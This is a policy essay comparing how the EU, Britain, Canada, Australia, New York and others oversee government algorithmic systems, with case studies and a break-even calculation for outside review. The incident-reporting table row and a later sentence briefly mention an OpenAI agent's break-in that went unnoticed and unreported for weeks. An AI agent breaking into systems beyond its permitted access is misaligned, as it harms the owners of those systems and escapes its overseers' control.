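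The delay is mainly because the technical standards are late. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that its system complies. Without one, a small company selling software to town councils has to work out for itself what counts as appropriate accuracy, and an authority in another country may disagree. The standards bodies must now also write unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product law, which would spare companies from proving the same thing twice.

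The EU's data protection authorities replied in January 2026 that AI was changing quickly and that lawmakers should keep any delay as short as possible. The benefits and asylum systems on the list are already in use, so the people they assess bear the risk while companies wait for the standards. Providers also had two years' notice of the original deadline.

The treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay. A system already on the market on 2 December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged. A welfare ministry that installs a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore run it until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk rules, while one that installs the same system a month later would have to meet them immediately. Ministries in a hurry could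 take advantage of this, though others will ask suppliers for compliant systems early to avoid replacing them.

Some of the amendments strengthen oversight. The Commission's AI Office gains clearer powers to demand information and inspect companies' premises. It alone will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. Providers and deployers also get a firmer legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, although Orrick notes that they have no duty to do so. A fairness test can be impossible without such data, so this change removes an obstacle for a benefits agency that wants to compare how often it wrongly flags people in different groups.

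### Britain's transparency standard

British government departments and their arm's-length bodies have had to comply with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard since February 2024, the minister Ian Murray told parliament in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). They must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or interacts with the public. Each record describes the tool's purpose, owner, data and risks, and how it fits into decisions. The standard covers rules-based tools as well as AI, so a system like Robodebt would not be exempt because it used simple arithmetic.

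Departments can use a tool without anyone approving it first. The standard is government policy, not a law with penalties, and departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the standard became compulsory.

In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government kept a register of AI systems. According to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), Murray described no separate list and pointed to the published records, which the government is still extending in phases. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from a missing record, because the department may not use such a tool or may not have written the record yet. Ministers also could not rely on the records to find every department that uses a widely sold model if researchers found a fault in it.

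The data protection regulator has legal powers to inspect how departments process personal data and to order them to stop unlawful processing. But a tool that uses data lawfully but works badly may fall outside its remit. This gap led the Joint Committee on Human Rights to call for a new regulator.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions, including rules-based systems. A department must publish its algorithmic impact assessment before launch, test for bias, tell people that automation is used, explain the result to them, and give them a way to challenge it. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns the system an impact level, which determines the department's other duties. At Level II and above, experts must review the system. They can come from a university or another government,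 unlike the internal reviewer under M-25-21. At Level III and above, a person must make the final decision.

The department answers the questions that set its own level, so a mistake in its answers can remove the need for expert review. If a department doesn't comply, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, can impose measures under Canada's financial administration law. In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, with more than 400 entries. Outsiders can use it to look for systems that should have a published assessment but don't.

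The Australian government has not finished carrying out the Robodebt commission's recommendations on automated decisions, but it has changed the tribunal system. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024, with a panel for cases that raise significant issues, and parliament revived a council that looks for problems across many decisions. These changes address one failure, in which a department repeatedly lost cases in private and carried on.

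Australia also requires agencies to publish statements about how they use AI. ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, a tracker that checks agencies' websites daily, shows that 112 of 126 agencies have published one, 11 are exempt and three have yet to. Compliance is much better than Britain's was in the first year, but the duty is lighter, because one general statement can cover a whole agency. The tracker rates the health and aged care department's statement as the most templated, with none of its wording unique. The department says its funding tool is not AI, so even a detailed statement might not have mentioned it.

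State governments have their own rules, such as the New South Wales framework for assessing AI projects. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that auditors in the state examined ten agencies and 15 AI projects. Agencies had put 13 of the projects through the framework, and the other two predated it. Four projects had no cyber risk assessment, and only one agency had considered AI in its purchasing documents and contracts.

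### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The European Union, Britain and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada signed in 2025. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them. Countries that ratify it must assess AI's risks to human rights, provide remedies, and maintain oversight bodies that act independently and have the powers, expertise and resources they need.

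The treaty's wording on oversight bodies comes closer to institutional oversight than anything in M-25-21 or the British standard. But each country decides which body qualifies, and could name an existing regulator with a small budget. Countries report on their progress to a conference of the treaty's members, which cannot fine them or hear complaints from individuals. The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

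### Who can know, inspect, stop and order redress

To deal with a fault completely, an outside body must be able to find out that the system exists, inspect it, stop it, and order redress for everyone the fault harmed, including people who never complained. The table shows who can do each of these things without going to court. Courts and tribunals in all these places can overturn unlawful decisions, but only after somebody brings a case.

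| | Know | Inspect | Stop | Order redress for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | The public, through yearly inventories | Inspectors general, GAO | The agency itself, under instructions from OMB | The agency itself |
| US military | Congress, and the public in part | Inspector general, GAO | The military itself, under the president | The military itself |
| European Union, from December 2027 | The public, through an EU database with some exceptions | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | The deployer itself |
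| Britain | The public, through published records | Data protection regulator, National Audit Office | Data protection regulator, if the use of personal data is unlawful | The department itself |
| Canada | The public, through published assessments | Auditor General, Privacy Commissioner | The department itself, under the Treasury Board | The department itself |
| Australia | The public, through general statements | Ombudsman, National Audit Office | The department itself | The department itself |

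Almost everywhere, outsiders can find out about AI systems and inspect them. Outside the European Union, the decision to stop a system usually rests with its deployer or with ministers and officials who also want agencies to adopt AI. Only the deployer can order redress for everyone affected. Parliaments can legislate for redress and ombudsmen can recommend it, but Robodebt's victims got most of their money back only after court cases.

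A legal right to inspect also may not be enough. Between March 2025 and September 2026, GAO audited the access that teams from the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting project, had to the computer systems of six agencies. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* reported that the SBA and Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's questions about this, and that the weather and ocean agency's lawyer argued GAO had no authority to ask. GAO replied that the law clearly gave it access. By the end of the audit, it still could not establish how much access the teams had. The audit concerned data security, not AI, but GAO would rely on the same right to inspect an AI system.

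## What stronger oversight would add, and what it would cost

Most proposals for reform would give outside bodies more power to find, test and stop AI systems. These proposals are relevant to the last two premises of the argument. Premise 3 is that such bodies would catch or repair more faults than agencies do now, and premise 4 is that the gain would outweigh the expense and delay.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) proposes eight reforms for Britain in *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free speech online. He wants to spare people from having to find faults themselves. The table matches seven common proposals, several of them his, with failures described in earlier sections.

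| Proposal | A failure it might have caught | A failure it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Public register, with duties scaled to reach | Hospitals that kept using Epic's sepsis model after Michigan found it weak | Robodebt, which was never a secret |
| Testing on local data before launch | Robodebt, if staff had compared averages with payslips | Australia's jobseeker software, which became unlawful when the law changed |
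| Audit by outsiders with access | The Dutch tax office's use of nationality | The 2010 crash, in which each program followed its own rules |
| Incident reporting with deadlines | The 29 days OpenAI took to report its agent's break-in | The 54 days before OpenAI noticed it |
| Power to suspend | The ten months Australia took to pause unlawful payment cancellations | The strike on the school in Minab, which nobody could undo |
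| Duties on suppliers | Epic's accuracy figures, which rested on billing codes | Australia's aged care rules, which the government wrote |
| Limits on what agencies may delegate | The ban on overriding Australia's aged care algorithm | The Dutch childcare checks, which officials made by hand |

### How the proposals would work

A register lists each system, the body that runs it and the company that supplied it. If the requirements increased with the number of people affected, a department could list a spelling checker in one line, while a system that decides payments for a million people would also need an outside audit and a plan for redress. By March 2026 British departments had published 125 records, up from 33 a year earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). Mackenzie-Gray Scott counts more than 1,500 public contracts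 for AI, worth a reported £3.35 billion. Many of those contracts involve no tool that needs a record, but the 125 records probably don't cover all the tools that do.

Testing on local data means running the system on the agency's own past cases, for which staff know the right answers. Mackenzie-Gray Scott also proposes that departments seek new approval before using a system for a new purpose, and that approval of high-risk systems lapse unless the department renews it. A renewal soon after the law changed might have exposed the fault in Australia's jobseeker software.

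Approval should also cover changes to the process around the software. HMRC, Britain's tax authority, used ordinary data matching, not AI, to compare Child Benefit records with airline data and find claimants who had left the country. A pilot in 2024 prevented an estimated £15 million in wrong payments. For the wider launch in August 2025, HMRC dropped an early check of payroll records without formally assessing the risk. It then suspended payments to 23,794 people, and more than 8,000 eligible claimants lost their money without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. Air traffic services are stricter about changes and often simulate them for several weeks without an incident before using them, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes.

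A power to suspend is easy to use on some systems and nearly impossible to use on others, such as software that pays pensions to millions of people. For those, a regulator would need narrower orders, for example one that freezes new debts while payments continue. Agencies would also need a way to work without the system. A fire at a South Korean government data centre in 2025 disabled 647 systems and cut off some services for weeks, according to Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues in *Governing with AI*.

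Suspending a system does not help the people it has already harmed, so an oversight body would also need the power to order redress. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 Child Benefit claimants, an average of about £63 each.

Duties on suppliers would require them to document their models, keep logs and let inspectors in. Régis and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI together, as they did with vaccines, so that contract terms a single customer could not get become standard.

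People who think the other measures come too late may favour limits on delegation. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that designers settle the important trade-offs before anyone sees an output. He would fix in advance what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone and which results force a pause. He accepts that someone must still check that the system stays within those limits. A limit on automatic decisions also doesn't cover systems that only give advice, even if people nearly always follow it. Régis and colleagues report that Spanish police followed an algorithm's risk scores for gender-based violence in 95% of cases.

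Mackenzie-Gray Scott sorts tasks by how much they vary and whether an error could interfere with human rights. He finds AI suitable for routine tasks with reversible errors, and unjustifiable for varied tasks where errors threaten rights, partly because he thinks AI handles variety badly. That reason is weaker now that language models have outscored doctors on written cases, but how much harm an error could do is still a good reason to restrict a system.

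### New York's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The audit compares how often applicants from different groups advance. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

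For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the software. The other employers may not all have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law applies only if the software's output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrides the other factors. An employer can say that a recruiter weighed the score alongside everything else, much as US agencies do when they remove the "high-impact" label.

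For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. The city kept no central collection, and some employers or auditors had overwritten the previous year's audit with the new one, so nobody could compare the two.

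Many of the audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example left the question about sex blank, and 10 of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would be 50 out of 150, or 33%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools with acceptable published ratios could fail in this way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access and whether to test the software alone or the whole hiring process.

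In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports. The department had received only two complaints in two years. One likely reason is that applicants often don't know that software screened them, according to the Comptroller's statement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has since promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

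New York's case shows that a duty to be audited achieves little if employers decide whether it applies, pay the auditor and publish the result, and nobody checks. It is weaker evidence about audits by a public body that picks its own cases. The Comptroller's office is such a body, and it found 17 problems where the city found one, which is some of the better evidence for premise 3.

### Near misses in aviation

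In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which still collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally does not punish people for unintentional breaches they report promptly. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates aircraft crashes and makes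 recommendations but cannot fine anyone.

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to change the incident reporting rules of the EU's AI Act so that reports would not expose the sender to liability and independent authorities would investigate incidents. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) recommends a similar scheme for AI in finance.

Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but incident reporting can't explain all of the improvement, because engines, simulators and cockpit warnings got better over the same period. Reporting also works in aviation partly because pilots usually notice a near miss and would have died in a crash, whereas a benefits official who signs a wrongful refusal may never learn of the mistake and loses nothing by it. Incident reporting therefore suits agents, vehicles and power plants, where failures are visible, better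 than it suits scoring systems. For scoring systems, inspectors need to check random samples for errors.

Immunity is also harder to justify for a company than for a pilot. One answer is a law that requires a company to report within, say, three days but lets its engineers report in confidence. If that law had applied to OpenAI, Australia would have heard about the break-in almost four weeks sooner.

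*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that collecting incident reports does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. Investigators must reconstruct each incident and then compare it with others. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers of AI agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used.

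### Medical devices after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 950 medical devices with AI by August 2024, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database. The paper warns that a database built for all medical devices may not capture problems peculiar to AI. For example, hospital staff would probably notice a broken pump, but they may not notice that a model has become less accurate because the hospital's patients have changed.

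Of 266 reports that involved machine-learning devices, 16% described actual harm and only 4% near misses, according to *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these reports, because the database does not record how often people used each device without trouble.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices, 60 of which accounted for 182 recalls. MedTech Dive reported that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation and that most involved products with no clinical validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study of 903 devices, also found that devices with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled.

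This supports testing before launch, since a trial could have found the kind of faults that appear within months. It isn't proof, because companies that skip trials may be less careful in other ways. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a low overall recall rate of 5.8%, below that of comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or their faults may be harder to see.

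Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, but they know the FDA can order one. No comparable system exists for the software that benefits agencies use. When an agency withdraws a faulty scoring model, no one has to tell the other agencies that use it.

### What a delay costs

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to predict which separated parents are about to stop paying child maintenance, so that caseworkers can step in. DWP estimates that the model keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves staff time equal to 49 full-time employees, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, published in October 2026. By that estimate, if an outside review had held the model back for three months, about 2,145 more cases would have gone into arrears, leaving maintenance for the children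 in those families unpaid.

The estimate of 715 may be too high. Payment was improving across the service, and the number of parents in its collection scheme who paid more than 90% of what they owed rose by about 27% in the year to March 2026, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *More money reaching children than ever thanks to Child Maintenance Service*. Some of the 715 might have stayed on track anyway, unless the estimate allows for that rise. This section still uses the figure as it stands.

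Suppose the model stays in use for five years. A three-month delay then causes 2,145 ÷ 5 = 429 cases of harm for each year of use. Suppose also that each year the model has a chance *p* of a fault that harms all of the roughly 100,000 cases it scores, each as badly as a spell of arrears would. If the review prevents half of such failures, it prevents 0.5 × *p* × 100,000 = 50,000*p* cases of harm a year. It breaks even when 50,000*p* = 429, so *p* is about 0.86%, or 1 in 117.

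| Assumption changed | Yearly chance of failure at which the review breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 117 |
| The delay is one month | 1 in 350 |
| The review prevents a tenth of failures | 1 in 23 |
| The fault does a tenth as much harm to each person | 1 in 12 |
| The fault does ten times as much harm to each person | 1 in 1,170 |
| The system covers ten times as many people and helps ten times as many | 1 in 117 |

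The number of people a system reaches cancels out of this calculation, because a larger system does more good as well as more harm. Reach matters again when the government pays the inspectors, since reviewing a system for ten million people costs much less than a hundred times as much as reviewing one for 100,000. The result depends mainly on the assumed severity of harm, which moves the threshold from 1 in 12 to 1 in 1,170 across the kinds of system that governments use. Changing the assumed delay by a month or two has a much smaller effect.

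Errors by the child maintenance model do relatively little harm. A wrong score usually leads a caseworker to look at a case that needed no attention, so a three-month wait would be worthwhile only if the model had more than about a 1 in 12 chance of failing each year. DWP was probably right not to wait.

Software that raises debts or stops payments is at the other end, where a false debt can easily do ten times the harm of a missed payment. Nobody has measured how often such systems fail nationally. But Australia had Robodebt and the unlawful payment cancellations within ten years, and Régis and colleagues cite a system in Michigan that falsely accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Even if Australia ran 50 comparable systems throughout those ten years, two failures would be a rate of 1 in 250 per system per year, well above the threshold of 1 in 1,170.

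A review need not cause delay if it runs alongside other work. The Department for Work and Pensions finished its impact assessments of the child maintenance model by April 2024 and gave the model to a wider group of caseworkers in March 2025, according to its *Child Maintenance Service (CMS)*. An outsider could have tested the model during those eleven months.

Outside bodies do not always ask agencies to go slower. The National Audit Office urged DWP to give staff more confidence to innovate within clear limits. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the government for doing too little with data analytics, which ministers say could save up to £6 billion a year in fraud and error. If they are right, delaying the whole programme by a month would cost up to £500 million, though the committee doubted that public bodies were ready to achieve the saving.

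*DWP boss* (Trendall, 2025) reports that Sir Peter Schofield, then DWP's senior official, told the committee that innovation needs scrutiny that is "forgiving" of mistakes. That is reasonable for small trials such as HMRC's pilot, but not for the launch, when HMRC dropped the payroll check. When HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026, it gave people a month to prove they were eligible before it stopped their money. It projects savings of £366 million over five years, so it evidently expects the scheme to pay for itself with the checks in place.

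### Paperwork

The White House presented its 2025 memo on agencies' use of AI as a way to free them from needless bureaucratic restrictions. The European Commission likewise proposed the Digital Omnibus to simplify the AI Act and make compliance cheaper. In Britain, by contrast, Open Rights Group director Jim Killock says "there are no effective and coherent mandatory rules" to make AI systems respect human rights (Open Rights Group's *MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026)).

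The White House and the Commission have a point about paperwork. For example, DWP's equality assessment concluded that the child maintenance model had no impact on any protected characteristic, such as sex or disability, but DWP had not measured the model's performance for separate groups of parents.

The model's published accuracy may also be misleading. In a test, 79% of the cases it flagged broke down, and it was right about 86% of all cases. But 47% of the records DWP used to build the model were cases of non-payment. If the test had the same mix, these figures imply that the model caught about 96% of the breakdowns and wrongly flagged about 23% of the other cases. In use, it scores parents who are currently paying, and fewer of them are likely to stop. If one in ten did, then at those rates only about a third of the parents it flagged would stop paying.

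An outsider with the monthly results could settle this in a day. Rules that required fewer documents and more measurements, such as the error rate in a random sample of decisions, would address much of the complaint about burden. They would also make it harder to comply through paperwork alone.

### Regulators that already exist

Governments often say that existing regulators can handle AI in their own sectors, and this is largely true where a sector has a regulator. The FDA knows medicine and California's DMV knows roads, and a general AI regulator would need years to learn either.

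But many public services have none. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said that Britain lacks regulators for recruitment and for "large chunks of the public sector like benefits and tax administration", as Computer Weekly reported. Most of the failures in the table occurred in those services. A new body that covered only these gaps would be cheaper than a general regulator and would duplicate less of the work that existing regulators do.

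### Staff, capture and power

A new body would struggle to hire because companies pay more than governments for people who understand AI. Régis and colleagues warn that this concentrates knowledge in the suppliers and weakens public oversight. New York's consumer department is an example of an overseer that lacked the skill or the will to do its job. The shortage has no quick remedy, but an understaffed inspector can still do useful work if it starts with the few systems whose faults would do the most harm, and if agencies have to supply the test results.

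An oversight body may also come under the influence of the companies it oversees. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of the tools covered by New York's law. Mackenzie-Gray Scott fears the same on a larger scale, with suppliers lobbying Parliament, courts and regulators while their systems become too embedded to remove. Régis and colleagues would include unions, academics and civil society in oversight bodies and protect whistleblowers. These precautions are sensible, but Régis and colleagues offer no evidence that they prevent regulatory capture.

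An overseer that resisted capture might become too powerful. Mackenzie-Gray Scott wants an authority with enforcement powers that is independent of government and industry and answers to Parliament. A body that could halt any department's software could also block policies that voters had chosen. Aviation reduces this danger by splitting the work. The board that investigates crashes cannot issue orders, and the FAA, which can, does not make the final finding on what caused a crash.

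Santoro's distinction between administrative and political errors suggests another limit. An inspector who found that the aged care algorithm had misread assessors' entries about dementia should be able to order a correction. But ministers should have to answer whether dementia ought to count for more than trouble with washing, because that is a question about who deserves public money.
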